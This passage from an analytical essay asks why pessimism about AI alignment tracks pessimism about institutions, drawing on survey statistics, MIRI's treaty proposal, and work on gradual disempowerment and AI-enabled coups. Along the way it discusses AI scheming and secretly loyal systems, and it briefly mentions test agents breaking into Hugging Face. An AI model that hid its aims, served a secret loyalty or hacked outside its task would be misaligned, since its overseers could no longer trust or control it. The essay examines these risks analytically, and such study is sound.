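But their finding about knowledge has not held up well. Pauer, Rutjens and colleagues (2024), in *Is the Effect of Trust on Risk Perceptions a Matter of Knowledge*, repeated the study with 1,070 American online workers and students in Germany and the Netherlands. They used 33 hazards, from bicycles to asteroid impacts, but did not include AI. People who trusted the authorities more did see less risk, but the correlation was only −0.22, so trust accounted for about 5% of the variation between people. Trust predicted perceived risk slightly better for hazards that people felt they understood, which is the opposite of what Siegrist and Cvetkovich reported.

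Pauer and colleagues also found that about 16% of the variation in risk ratings came from differences between participants, some of whom gave consistently higher ratings. A general tendency to worry could therefore make someone pessimistic about both alignment and governments, even if no fact about AI contributed to either view.

The importance of trust also varies with the hazard and the group of people, according to Siegrist's (2021) research review, *Trust and Risk Perception*. The usual link between higher trust and lower perceived risk can even reverse. In a survey about illegal downloading, *Risk, Benefit, and Moderators of the Affect Heuristic* found that people who trusted the industry and its regulators more saw more risk, since an effective regulator adds to the risk for someone who downloads music illegally. Something similar might apply to AI companies, because a person who thinks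 highly of their engineers may expect them to build dangerously powerful systems sooner.

Trust in institutions may matter less for views on AI than for views on some other technologies. Zhang and Dafoe (2020), in *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 2,000 Americans in June 2018. Only 26% had at least a fair amount of confidence in the federal government to manage AI in the public's interest, and 41% had that much in technology companies. Yet people who trusted these institutions were no more likely to support developing AI than people who didn't. On a scale of support from −2 to 2, a one-point difference in trust went with a difference of between −0.03 and 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero. Earlier researchers, by contrast, had found that people who distrust industry and regulators are warier of genetically modified food and nanotechnology.

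That null result is only weak evidence about alignment. Zhang and Dafoe asked whether respondents supported AI, not how dangerous they thought it was, and had not planned this analysis in advance. They also introduced AI with examples such as translating languages and blocking spam, which people can support whatever they think of Congress.

More recent surveys about AI have measured trust and perceived risk together, but they define trust narrowly or differently. *Ethical concerns toward medical artificial intelligence and acceptance intentions* found that people who saw more risk in medical AI tended to report less trust. *Benefit–Risk Perceptions and Public GenAI Acceptance*, a 2026 survey experiment, measures trust in regulators by asking whether people would be comfortable giving the central government data about their use of AI. Someone could be comfortable with that and still doubt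 that officials can supervise an AI laboratory.

### Does distrust cause the fear?

Where trust and perceived risk go together, researchers disagree about why. On the "causal chain" account, people's trust in a regulator affects how much risk they see in the technology, which then affects whether they accept it. On the "associationist" account, people have an overall feeling about the technology and express it in all their answers about the technology, including answers about its regulator. The psychologists Richard Eiser, Susan Miles and Lynn Frewer argued for the associationist account in 2002, in research on food technologies.

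Poortinga and Pidgeon (2005), in *Trust in Risk Regulation*, used three sets of data on British public opinion of GM food to test whether trust in regulators is a cause or an expression of how acceptable people find the food. They concluded that it is an expression. People's general good or bad feeling about GM food accounted for much of the connection between perceived risk, perceived benefit, trust and acceptability.

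Surveys can't settle whether distrust causes fear or a general feeling drives both, because both accounts predict that people who distrust regulators will see more risk. According to *Competence‐Based and Integrity‐Based Trust as Predictors of Acceptance of Carbon Dioxide Capture*, the evidence for the causal chain was all correlational until researchers began testing it by experiment. In 2021 Siegrist was still asking for more experiments. The two accounts predict different things about AI. If distrust causes fear, a scandal at a regulator should make people more pessimistic about alignment. If a general feeling drives both, the scandal should matter much less than a film or a conversation that makes people dislike AI.

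Another way to test the general-feeling account is to ask whether technical pessimists also think AI has little to offer. They should if dislike of AI lies behind both pessimisms, because people who judge by feeling tend to see a disliked technology as both dangerous and useless. Siegrist and Cvetkovich found that people who saw more risk in a hazard also saw less benefit, and that this connection weakened after controlling for trust.

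Many of the best-known pessimists about alignment also think advanced AI could do great good. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares gives very high odds of disaster, but he also hopes that people will use an advanced AI to end the period of danger and then make sure that "the future is rad". Similarly, in the survey about medical AI, respondents who perceived more risk tended to have a more favourable attitude. General dislike probably explains more about the public's opinion of AI than about the opinions of people who have read Carlsmith's report.

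Something broader than a feeling about AI might still explain the link. Carlsmith guessed that he disagrees with Soares because he gives more weight to comparatively optimistic possibilities on many questions, including how easy alignment is, how abruptly AI will improve and how competent civilization is. He therefore has real doubts about many premises to which Soares gives more than 90%. Carlsmith could be more hopeful by temperament, or he could be more inclined to spread his credence across several possibilities where Soares commits to one. The two could also have considered each question on its merits and kept disagreeing.

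This research is also hard to apply to the two pessimisms because Pauer and colleagues asked people how risky each hazard was for their country as a whole. That risk depends on how well the authorities manage the hazard, so people who trust the authorities should give lower ratings even if they are unbiased. The question is closer to "how likely is an AI catastrophe?" than to "how hard is alignment?". The link between trust and beliefs about the difficulty of alignment may be weaker than −0.22.

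Still, that figure gives a rough limit on how much general trust can explain. If trust were the only link between technical and institutional pessimism, the correlation between them would be the product of their correlations with trust. If those are −0.22 for technical pessimism and −0.6 for institutional pessimism (the second figure is a guess), the product is about 0.13. Even if institutional pessimism were nothing but a lack of general trust, the product would be only 0.22. To produce the 0.81 found among the reviewers, a shared attitude would need a correlation of about 0.9 with both kinds of pessimism, far stronger than anything Pauer and colleagues found for trust. The reviewers aren't typical of the public, and a specific attitude, such as distrust of Silicon Valley, might matter more to them than general trust. But general trust alone probably accounts for only a small part of the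 association.

### Institutions inside the question about alignment

Carlsmith's third premise compares the difficulty of building an aligned system with the difficulty of building a misaligned one that is "at least superficially attractive to deploy". How attractive a system has to look depends on who deploys it, so the premise is not only about engineering.

If no company would ever release an AI that had shown the slightest sign of bad intent, a misaligned AI could reach the public only by fooling excellent testers, and building one that good at deception might be about as hard as building an aligned one. But if companies would release almost anything that made money, it would be easy to build a misaligned system that they would deploy, and much harder by comparison to build an aligned one. The premise is therefore more probable in the second case, although nothing about neural networks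 has changed.

Soares suspects that much of his disagreement with Carlsmith is about this clause, because he expects the people in charge to feel cornered and persuade themselves that things are fine. This expectation is one reason his answer to a question called Alignment Difficulty is higher.

Carlsmith's wording also makes alignment depend partly on institutions. He asks about systems that would be "practically" aligned, meaning that they don't seek power in unintended ways under the conditions they actually meet after deployment. A company that keeps its AI away from the internet and other people's money gives it fewer chances to go wrong, so the same AI might be practically aligned at one company but not at another.

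Someone who thinks alignment is easy but people will bungle it anyway has no obvious place to record this opinion. Carlsmith mentioned that possibility when he and Soares discussed routes to disaster outside the premises. A reviewer who is worried about bungling may well give Alignment Difficulty a higher number because of it.

### The alignment tax

Writers on AI safety use the term "alignment tax" for the extra money, computing power, time or lost usefulness involved in building a system that does what its developers intend, compared with building an equally capable system without that assurance. Nobody would have a reason to cut corners if the tax were zero, and no amount of care would be enough if it were infinite. In a 2019 talk, Christiano separated reducing the tax, which is mostly a research task, from getting people to accept it, which depends on how much they care and whether they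 can coordinate.

How heavy the tax feels depends on what competitors do. If a safe system costs 10% more to run, that could ruin a company whose rivals skip the expense, but the same 10% would hardly trouble the company if the law made all of them pay it.

Two people who agree on how much time alignment needs may also rate its difficulty differently only because they expect different things from institutions. Suppose that once a laboratory can build a very capable AI, it needs another four years to make that AI safe. Ana expects the laboratory to have a one-year lead over its nearest rival, leaving it three years short, so she tells a survey that alignment is hard. Ben expects governments to agree on a six-year delay and enforce it, leaving the laboratory two years to spare, so he answers that alignment is easy.

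A survey of people like Ana and Ben would show a correlation between the two pessimisms even if beliefs about the technical problem were unrelated to beliefs about institutions. Suppose respondents divide evenly among four opinions about how much safety work a laboratory needs. Half of each group expect a one-year lead, as Ana does, and half expect a six-year delay, as Ben does. Everyone says "hard" if the work would take longer than the time they expect to have.

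| Safety work needed | Answer from someone expecting a one-year lead | Answer from someone expecting a six-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | Easy | Easy |
| Two years | Hard | Easy |
| Four years | Hard | Easy |
| Eight years | Hard | Hard |

Three quarters of the people who expect only a short lead say that alignment is hard, compared with one quarter of those who expect a long delay. The correlation between "alignment is hard" and "institutions will not buy time" is 0.5, and it comes entirely from the wording of the question. If only half of the respondents judged difficulty by the lead they expected, and the others called any problem hard if it needed more than three years of work, the correlation would be 0.25.

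Survey respondents sometimes answer a slightly different question from the one they were asked. Zhang and Dafoe asked Americans how important it was for companies and governments to manage various AI problems carefully. Respondents rated an accident that could kill 10% or more of all humans as slightly less important than value alignment. The survey described value alignment as the fear that AI systems might unintentionally act against their users' values, for instance by physically harming people. Zhang and Dafoe attribute the lower rating to people thinking the accident unlikely, although a separate question had already asked how likely it was. If people let probability affect their answers about importance, they can easily let their views of institutions affect their answers about how difficult alignment is. They could do the same when responding to the statement about turning off AIs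 in Field's survey.

Wording could therefore explain much of the association, perhaps a correlation of 0.25 to 0.5 in a survey that asks vaguely how hard alignment is. Two results suggest that it explains less of the association among Carlsmith's reviewers. First, if reviewers gave higher answers to Alignment Difficulty because they expected careless deployment, they should also have given higher answers to High-Impact Failures, which depends directly on how carefully companies deploy AI. The rank correlation between those two premises was only about 0.10, though it was 0.51 without Anonymous 1. Second, the superforecasters, who answered the same six premises, gave a high figure for Alignment Difficulty and a very low one for Disempowerment.

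Researchers could measure the effect of wording by asking each person both how hard alignment is and how many years of work it would take a laboratory with no competitors and no deadline. If the association with institutional pessimism were much weaker for the second question, much of the original association would have come from the wording.

### Who gets heard

The way a sample is selected can also create an association between the two kinds of pessimism. Suppose each person's estimate of the risk from AI is the product of two credences, one that alignment is hard and one that institutions would fail if it is. Across people, the two credences are unrelated and spread evenly between 0 and 1. Suppose also that the public hears only from people whose estimate is above 0.5, because they are alarmed enough to campaign, or below 0.1, because they are annoyed enough to argue back.

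The proportion of people with an estimate above *a* is 1 − *a* + *a* ln *a*, where ln is the natural logarithm, so 15% of people have an estimate above 0.5. The proportion below 0.1 is 0.1 − 0.1 ln 0.1, or 33%. So the public hears from about 48% of people.

Both credences average about 0.81 among the alarmed and about 0.29 among the unconcerned. The people the public hears from therefore include many who are high on both and many who are low on both. This creates a correlation of 0.27 among them, even though the correlation in the whole population is exactly zero.

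Within the alarmed group, the correlation between the two credences is −0.42. Members need a product above 0.5, so being less pessimistic about one thing forces them to be more pessimistic about the other. Someone who puts hard alignment at 0.55 must put institutional failure above 0.91, while someone who is almost certain that alignment is hard can have a much milder opinion of institutions. The average product of the two credences is 0.657, which is 0.0064 less than the product of their averages, and dividing −0.0064 by the variance of 0.0152 gives −0.42.

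In the combined group, the gap between the alarmed and the unconcerned adds 0.060 to the covariance (a measure of how two quantities vary together), and the negative relationships within the two groups subtract 0.030. Dividing the remaining 0.031 by the variance of 0.112 gives 0.27.

Small changes in who gets heard make a big difference.

| People heard | Share of the population | Correlation between the two credences |
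|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100% | 0 |
| Risk above 0.5 only | 15% | −0.42 |
| Risk below 0.1 only | 33% | −0.59 |
| Risk between 0.1 and 0.5 only | 52% | −0.61 |
| Risk above 0.5 or below 0.1 | 48% | 0.27 |
| Risk above 0.7 or below 0.05 | 25% | 0.31 |
| Risk above 0.1 only | 67% | −0.23 |

In the rows with two groups, the unconcerned outnumber the alarmed. An organiser who invited equal numbers from both sides would raise the correlation from 0.27 to 0.41, or from 0.31 to 0.61 with the stricter limits of 0.7 and 0.05. A conference or magazine feature that gives the two sides equal space can make the two pessimisms look closely connected even if they are unrelated. The organisers of the 2023 adversarial collaboration chose their participants in a similar way, though with different limits.

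Selection does not always exaggerate the association, as the last row of the table shows. AI Impacts, which ran the 2022 survey that Bensinger cited, later received answers from 2,778 researchers, about 14% of the roughly 20,000 it had invited. Half of those who answered put the chance of extinction or a similarly permanent disempowerment at 5% or more. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions, because he thought many of them assumed the point of view of people who expect disaster. If researchers who see little danger tend to refuse for that reason, the survey misses the lowest estimates. In the example, removing everyone below 0.1 turns a correlation of zero into −0.23, so this kind of selection would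 hide a real association.

Other people decline for reasons that have less to do with their opinions. Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, told Scientific American that she generally doesn't answer emails from strangers asking her to do more work. She suspects that such surveys attract people who get less email or want their views heard, and therefore more junior researchers. Katja Grace, who led the survey, defended asking the question and said that her team had tried to reach more people than in earlier rounds. A larger sample will still be skewed if the same kinds of people keep declining.

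A negative correlation between alarmed people's two credences isn't enough to show selection. The table shows a negative correlation in every slice of the population, including the quiet middle, because sorting people by the product of two unrelated numbers always produces one. A negative correlation among alarmed people would show only that the two credences were not closely connected to begin with. If everybody's two credences were equal, the correlation inside the alarmed group would be 1.

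A better test would include people who don't usually speak publicly about AI risk. Researchers could draw a random sample from a list, such as everyone who published at a particular conference, ask each person both questions, and send a much shorter questionnaire to those who didn't reply. They could also record who had written or spoken in public about AI risk. A real association would remain in the full sample, whereas one produced entirely by selection would appear only among the people who had spoken out.

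The ten reviewers allow a small check of this kind. Multiplying each reviewer's figures for Alignment Difficulty, High-Impact Failures and Disempowerment gives a combined estimate similar to the product in the example. Kokotajlo and Lifland are above 0.5, and four others are below 0.1. But Nanda, Levinstein and Wallace are between 0.21 and 0.28, and Tarsney is at 0.1, so a filter that removed the middle would have removed these four. Open Philanthropy may have looked for reviewers with a range of views, which would have a weaker effect in the same direction. Selection of this sort is unlikely to account for much of the 0.81. It could account for much more of the impression readers get from books, podcasts and public debates, which need not include anyone who thinks the risk is about 20%.

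## People who hold the two beliefs apart

Even with a correlation of 0.81, many people can be pessimistic about only one of the two questions. If both sets of opinions follow a bell curve, the share of people who are above the median on one and below it on the other is arccos(*r*)/π, where *r* is the correlation. This share is about 20% when *r* is 0.81 and a third when *r* is 0.5. A few well-known exceptions therefore don't refute the association. Their reasoning is still informative, because each of them must rely on some assumption that keeps pessimism about one question from leading to pessimism about the other.

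### MIRI gives up on research and turns to governments

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, began in 2000, aiming to build superintelligence as fast as possible. Yudkowsky assumed then that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. He decided he was wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment. By the end of 2020 Soares had written that its latest research programme had "largely failed".

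In January 2024 MIRI announced that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research. Its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, explained that MIRI had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and that the public and politicians had responded to its warnings better than it expected. Yudkowsky's article in *TIME* calling for a worldwide moratorium was the magazine's most visited page for a week. At a Senate forum that Bourgon attended, Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, opened by asking the guests for their probability of doom. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) describes the institute as more pessimistic about alignment and more hopeful, "relatively speaking", about an agreement between governments to stop.

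So the two beliefs moved in opposite directions in the same people over about a year, but both were very pessimistic to begin with. Bourgon wrote that policy efforts "seem very unlikely to save us", and that every other plan looked worse. In December, MIRI (2024) called an extinction-level catastrophe "extremely likely" unless governments suspended frontier research. Anyone who accepts both statements expects a catastrophe.

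An organisation can reasonably advocate a treaty that it expects to fail. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it gives alignment research a 1% chance of succeeding in time and a treaty a 10% chance, and thinks its own work could raise either figure by a tenth of its value. Working on research would add 0.1 percentage points to the chance of survival, and working on the treaty would add 1 point. The organisation should choose the treaty, even though the treaty would still have about a 90% chance of failing.

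One MIRI staff member disagreed with the change, writing in a footnote to the announcement that they expected more from influencing laboratories and building a scientific consensus than from hoping for substantial regulation within one to three years.

### A treaty that asks a great deal of governments

In November 2025 MIRI published a draft of the agreement it wants, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) start from the claim that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable. They argue that the limit has to be low because nobody can reliably predict which system will be the first dangerous one, and that a halt has to cover the whole world. They estimate that an American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and a pause by both countries perhaps a couple of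 years before somebody else did.

The draft works mainly by controlling chips. It would forbid any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ calculations. By 2025, about 30 models had already been trained with more than ten times that amount. Smaller runs above 10²² would need monitoring and approval. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000, would have to move to a monitored site.

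Limits on computing power alone would not be enough for long, because algorithms keep improving. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, then after ten years a developer could match a training run of 10²⁴ operations with about 1/59,000 of the computation. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research on better algorithms and more efficient chips, although they say they dislike the idea.

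Under the agreement described in MIRI's *Summary* (2026), an executive council, at first just the United States and China, would decide by consensus. Inspectors from both countries would have to approve each monitored run. If sanctions and other measures failed, members could use cyber or military attacks against a project to build superintelligence.

This is a great deal to ask of the governments that Soares expected to waste the lessons of a pandemic. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will does not exist, but they believe it would if world leaders understood the danger. That assumption separates MIRI's two beliefs. On that assumption, governments are mainly uninformed, which publicity can fix, whereas the theory in *Inadequate Equilibria* also covers well-informed people who are stuck. Both views can be true if, as in the earlier race example, people are alarmed enough that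 trust becomes the main obstacle.

Bourgon makes the same argument in a 2026 podcast interview, Clearer Thinking's *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* He says that when policymakers in Washington hear the laboratories' plans, they often reply that the plans sound crazy. His historical example is *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that depressed President Reagan and, in Bourgon's view, helped bring him to negotiate with Gorbachev. The resulting treaty came four years after the film, and Bourgon doesn't think we have 10 or 20 years to build up an AI agreement slowly. He also points out that everybody had already seen what nuclear weapons could do, because they had destroyed two cities.

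MIRI's hope for governments is the product of two estimates, the chance that leaders will understand the danger in time and the chance that they would stop if they did. Someone might put these at 10% and 70%, which makes 7%. This person would sound optimistic if asked whether governments could cope, but pessimistic, like Soares, if asked whether they will.

A more serious objection is that the halt might not achieve its purpose. Bourgon describes a treaty as a stopgap of perhaps 10 or 20 years, because better algorithms would eventually make it unenforceable. According to MIRI's 2024 announcement, Yudkowsky and Soares think people at their present ability shouldn't attempt alignment at all. They would rather enhance human intelligence, for instance by running copies of human brains on computers, and leave the problem to the smarter people who result. One commenter thought such copies were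 many decades away, in which case the treaty would lapse before anyone could use them. Carlsmith adds that enhanced humans might not be safe either, since we are comfortable with human motives partly because other people can stop any one person, which might not be true of someone greatly enhanced.

Some of the early steps on MIRI's proposed path have happened. The path begins with a joint promise not to use AI for things such as attacks on critical infrastructure, and continues with secure channels between American and Chinese officials. The new hotline between the two governments resembles those channels. The hard part, verified limits on training, comes later. MIRI also keeps a memo, updated in October, of Chinese statements in favour of global AI governance.

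### What campaigners expect

*A Narrow Path* (2024), by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, also advocates a halt. It proposes that governments prevent superintelligence for 20 years, build international oversight in that time, and only then develop transformative AI under human control. Like MIRI's draft, it is a plan for what institutions should do and doesn't imply that they probably will.

PauseAI, an international campaign group, wants a pause under a binding treaty. On its list of risk estimates, its founder, Joep Meindertsma, gives a 40% chance of catastrophe, with a note that the remaining 60% "consists largely of" the possibility of pausing. If he means that a pause will probably happen, he is pessimistic about technical alignment but has considerable faith in institutions. David Gould of PauseAI Australia is less hopeful. His initial gut feeling was that a pause treaty had about a 15%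 chance of happening. He says recent events have raised his estimate, though it's "still nowhere near 50%".

PauseAI argues that campaigning is worthwhile even at such odds because a movement must already exist when a political opportunity opens. A commenter on *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement* worried that somebody else will use the political will the campaigners gather. Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission to protect the public from railway companies, but the railways arguably ended up using it to suppress competition. Someone persuaded by this could think a strong political response is likely and still expect it to fail.

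Bourgon thinks the people called doomers are, in a sense, the optimists. He says company leaders call the race inevitable and hope to solve the safety problems on the way. Scher and colleagues report that Elon Musk has indicated he joined the race because he believed it would happen without him. Racing makes most sense to people who expect coordination to fail but think alignment is manageable, so the laboratories have probably contained many people who are pessimistic about institutions but not about alignment. Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist at Britain's AI Security Institute, told the interviewer Tom Reed that agreement among fewer than ten people could slow AI, but that none of the laboratories' chief executives wanted to hear it. Amodei and Altman have since called for a slower pace, so at least some executives now expect more from coordination than Irving thought they did.

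### Losing control to obedient machines

Solving alignment technically might not save people from bad institutions. In these arguments, AI systems may do exactly what their developers or users intend, and disaster comes from what those people want or from the pressures on them.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) begins by observing that economies, governments and cultures mostly serve human interests. This is partly because people deliberately keep them that way, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need people. About 60% of American national income has gone to workers for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. A government funded by its citizens' taxes has a reason to keep them productive and fairly content.

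If AI does the work better and more cheaply, institutions have less reason to serve people. A state that lives mostly on taxes from AI companies needs its citizens less, and workers who can be replaced have nothing to threaten employers with. A company that insists on human oversight also falls behind, even if every AI does as it is told. As an invented example, suppose two firms start out equal, and the one that keeps people in charge grows by 5% a year while the other grows by 10%. After 20 years the second firm has about 72% of their combined business, and after 50 years about 91%.

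Kulveit and colleagues expect coordination to be difficult because changes in each part of society would affect the others. Companies that grow rich from replacing people can spend the money to influence laws and public opinion, making it easier to replace more people. The economy might boom in the meantime, so people's loss of influence would be easy to miss. They conclude that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is not sufficient, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing that loss of influence.

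One objection is that aligned AIs would help. If everyone had an expert adviser that was really on their side, it could explain what was happening while people still had their votes and savings, and they could tax AI companies or protect human control by law. This is a good objection to the claim that nobody would notice. It's weaker against the claim that nobody would act, because a country that slowed its AI economy could fall behind its rivals, like the cautious firm. Someone can be optimistic about alignment and pessimistic about institutions here if they assume that each AI serves its operator and that the operators' separate decisions add up to an outcome none of them wants.

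Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe a faster version in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Anyone seizing a country by force has needed soldiers and officials to cooperate. In August 1991, a coup in Moscow failed partly because troops, including an elite KGB unit, would not storm the Russian parliament. AI systems could remove this obstacle by doing the work of soldiers and officials. The paper identifies three dangers: AI workers that are openly loyal to the head of a state or company, systems that a developer has secretly made loyal to someone, and a small group with sole access to AI abilities such as weapons design or hacking.

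AIs that reliably obey would help people plotting a coup, and a government that couldn't control its AIs would be foolish to use them in one. The best objection is that developers could use the same alignment techniques to make AIs obey the law and refuse to take part. Davidson and colleagues recommend this, along with outside checks for secret loyalties and wider access to the most powerful systems. But the people best placed to write the rules and carry out the checks include those the rules would restrain. MIRI uses a related argument for its proposed treaty. Scher and colleagues expect that, on the present course, perhaps one to ten people would control the first superintelligence, so they think a halt would threaten freedom less, even with its inspections and surveillance.

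Michael Nielsen, a physicist and writer, thinks the danger of superintelligence is the power it gives whoever has it. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), he imagines a member of a doomsday cult asking for a virus that spreads like measles and kills like Ebola. One such cult, Aum Shinrikyo in Japan, had more than 10,000 members and killed people in the 1990s with sarin it had made.

A well-aligned AI would refuse dangerous requests, but Nielsen argues that a deep understanding of nature produces dangerous knowledge as well as useful knowledge, as quantum mechanics led to both modern medicine and nuclear weapons. Armies and open-source developers will want systems without restrictions, and removing the restrictions is cheap. The biologist Kevin Esvelt found that a few hundred dollars was enough to adapt a freely available model to give much more help with making pandemic viruses. Nielsen also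 thinks much alignment work speeds up progress towards catastrophic abilities.

Nielsen takes seriously what he calls the best sceptical response, that humanity would screen DNA orders, use the police and intelligence agencies, and have superintelligence on its side too. He agrees that people have dealt with thousands of new technologies by fixing problems as they appeared, and objects only that this works if abilities grow slowly enough for institutions to keep up. One of his own examples gives some hope. Scientists working towards mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms that immune systems might not recognise, publicly gave up the work before anyone had made one, though only a few laboratories had to agree. Nielsen's pessimism about institutions doesn't depend on pessimism about alignment, because he assumes that a machine's abilities are dangerous whatever its own goals are, but it does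 depend on a forecast of how fast those abilities will grow.

### Easy alignment and bad regulation

Nora Belrose, then a researcher at the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI, and Quintin Pope came to nearly the opposite conclusion in *AI is easy to control* (2023). They argue that most children turn out reasonably well even though parents and societies shape their values by crude methods and can't see into their brains. AI developers, by contrast, can read and change every number in a neural network, and training adjusts all of those numbers towards the behaviour that developers reward. They also argue that a model should learn human values early because those values are so common in the training data. They put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at about 1%.

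The strongest objection is that reading a model's numbers isn't the same as understanding them. Scher and colleagues point out that nobody can say with certainty why an AI made a particular choice. Training also responds only to what a model does during training, so it may not remove an aim that stays hidden throughout. Belrose answers that a secret plot would be of no use to the model, and that training tends to favour simpler solutions.

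In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (February 2024), Belrose and Pope disputed the claim that AIs will probably scheme because there are far more possible schemers than honest systems. They argued that networks that memorise their training examples also far outnumber networks that learn the general pattern, yet training regularly finds ones that learn the pattern. They put the chance of scheming arising spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. The break-in at Hugging Face is evidence against the broad claim that AI is easy to control. It is weaker evidence against their narrower claim about spontaneous scheming, since the agents were in a test that encouraged hacking.

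Belrose had argued in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (September 2023) that a pause would leave researchers with only weak models to study, push development underground and into countries with looser rules, and make a sudden jump in capabilities more likely when it ended. For example, if the available computing power doubled every year during a four-year pause, developers could then immediately train a model with 16 times as much. MIRI's draft agreement would address part of this by tracking chips and limiting research. But Scher and colleagues concede that a country that broke the agreement could move quickly if the chips still existed, whereas getting rid of them and the factories that make them might add a decade or more to the time it needed.

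Events since 2023 support part of Belrose's case. Researchers learned things from the agents of 2026 that they could not have learned from GPT-4. But they learned some of these things from an attack on another company, and pause campaigners would rather avoid learning that way.

Belrose distrusts governments' ability to run a pause, but she isn't pessimistic about institutions in general. She expects developers and researchers to do most of the safety work through ordinary trial and error. She can distrust governments and still be optimistic about alignment because she assumes this process doesn't need a regulator to make it safe. The two views are still partly linked, because a badly designed pause does more harm relative to its benefits if alignment was going to be easy anyway.

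### Schools of thought, and what they count against

Each of these views has a group of people behind it. MIRI and PauseAI have staff or volunteers who argue with one another over strategy, the work on gradual disempowerment comes from researchers at several institutions, and Belrose and Pope belong to a looser group of technical optimists. But fewer of them than it first appears are clearly optimistic about one question and pessimistic about the other. MIRI has very little hope for either research or governments, though it has more for governments. Kulveit and colleagues say that solving alignment wouldn't be enough, but that doesn't mean they think it's easy. The superforecasters, who found alignment hard and disempowerment unlikely, are a clearer case than any of the campaigners.

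General pessimism doesn't explain MIRI's change of strategy, since it would have made the staff lose hope in governments as well as in research. A belief in rapid progress doesn't explain it by itself either. GPT-4 made some of them expect dangerous AI sooner, which leaves governments less time, but their hope for governments rose because they had separate evidence about how politicians and the public reacted. Explaining away fits MIRI's case better. MIRI still concludes from the laboratories' behaviour that they are reckless, and it excuses governments largely because it thinks they haven't yet understood the problem.

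Worries about gradual disempowerment and AI-enabled coups count against the idea that institutional pessimism is only technical pessimism in another form. Neither worry depends on alignment taking extra time or money (the alignment tax), or on treating the laboratories' calm as evidence. Nielsen's argument does not weaken the case that speed has an effect. Belrose's views are hard to reconcile with the theory that general distrust drives both pessimisms, because she distrusts regulators but sees little danger in AI.

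These cases don't show how common such combinations are, and the best data would have missed some combinations. Carlsmith's premises cover only AIs that seek power in unintended ways. A reviewer who expected obedient AIs to leave people powerless could therefore have given low probabilities for both Alignment Difficulty and Disempowerment, and would have looked optimistic about everything.

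## Does shared evidence justify the correlation?

Someone who is pessimistic about both alignment and institutions may have followed the evidence on each question. They may also have picked up both views from people they know, who tend to hold them together. Philosophers have argued about the same possibility in American politics, where a voter's view of gun control predicts their view of the minimum wage fairly well.

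### Whole sets of opinions

Hrishikesh Joshi, in *What Are the Chances You're Right About Everything?*, discusses a survey in which 406 online workers responded to nine political claims. Those who thought illegal immigration was a serious problem tended to oppose stricter gun control (a correlation of −0.385), and those who wanted a higher minimum wage tended to believe that the police target African Americans unfairly (0.441). The strongest correlation, between opposing abortion and opposing gay marriage, had a magnitude of 0.544, well below the 0.81 among Carlsmith's ten reviewers. Joshi considers most of the nine claims orthogonal, meaning that a position on one doesn't commit anyone to a position on another. He argues that a voter who agrees with one side on all of them should become less confident.

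Joshi compares politics with a hard yes-or-no physics quiz. The physicists' answers gather around the truth, and everyone else's scatter because they are guessing, so the physicists can ignore the disagreement. In politics, people's answers form two clusters. If one side is right about nearly everything in dispute, the other side is wrong about nearly everything, which is far worse than guessing. A person who guesses on nine such questions gets all nine wrong about once in 512 tries. Joshi considers several explanations for how so many people could do so badly, including lower intelligence, distrust of experts and different moral instincts. He thinks moral instincts are the most promising, but either side could claim that its own instincts are the sound ones. He finds it more plausible that neither side has a monopoly on truth.

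This argument has little force against someone who holds only two pessimistic beliefs, since a guesser gets both questions wrong a quarter of the time. But many pessimists also believe that dangerous AI will arrive soon, that its abilities will increase suddenly, that misaligned AIs will hide their aims, and that most experts are mistaken. If all these questions were unrelated, Joshi's challenge would apply to pessimists who hold all of these beliefs and to optimists who hold the opposite ones.

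Joshi makes an exception for opinions that rest on one principle. An engineer who believes that gravity on the Moon is 2.62 m/s², when it is really 1.62, will get every landing calculation wrong because of that one error. Takeoff speed could play the same role for AI. Wrongly expecting a fast takeoff will tend to make people too pessimistic about both researchers and legislators.

However, Joshi is wary of defences like this. He considers the idea that American liberals are united by a concern for the worst off, and replies that this concern doesn't settle whether to raise the minimum wage, because economists disagree about whether doing so helps the poor. Similarly, a belief in fast takeoff supports pessimism about institutions only if one also makes the separate assumption that governments would do much better with more time, and some people doubt that.

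In *The Rational Partisan*, a reply to Joshi, Brian Hedden argues that people in a cluster should become more confident that they are right about everything. He imagines a large population in which some people think for themselves and each of them is right 60% of the time on every question. On ten questions, each has only a 0.6% chance of getting them all right (0.6¹⁰). But the fully correct set of answers is more common among them than any other single set, so a cluster forms around the truth. Other clusters form because some people copy all their answers from an opinion leader. If there are two clusters and you are at the centre of one, your chance of being right about everything is about 50% rather than 0.6%.

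Hedden accepts that, on each question that divides the two clusters, your confidence should fall to about 50% unless you have other evidence. But he thinks people often do have such evidence, including direct evidence about the question and their memory of how they reached their view.

His model also explains why a cluster exists without justifying a correlation. Suppose there are only two questions, and independent thinkers are right about each 60% of the time, whether or not they are right about the other. Among them, the correlation is zero. If half the population are followers instead, divided equally between a leader who is right about both questions and one who is wrong about both, the correlation rises to about 0.5, entirely because the followers copy their leaders.

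Hedden thinks copying can be rational, since in his simplest model a follower is as likely to be right as a leader. But copying reduces how much other people should learn from the followers. If a hundred people are pessimistic about alignment and institutions because they read the same writer, their agreement is hardly more evidence than the writer's opinion alone.

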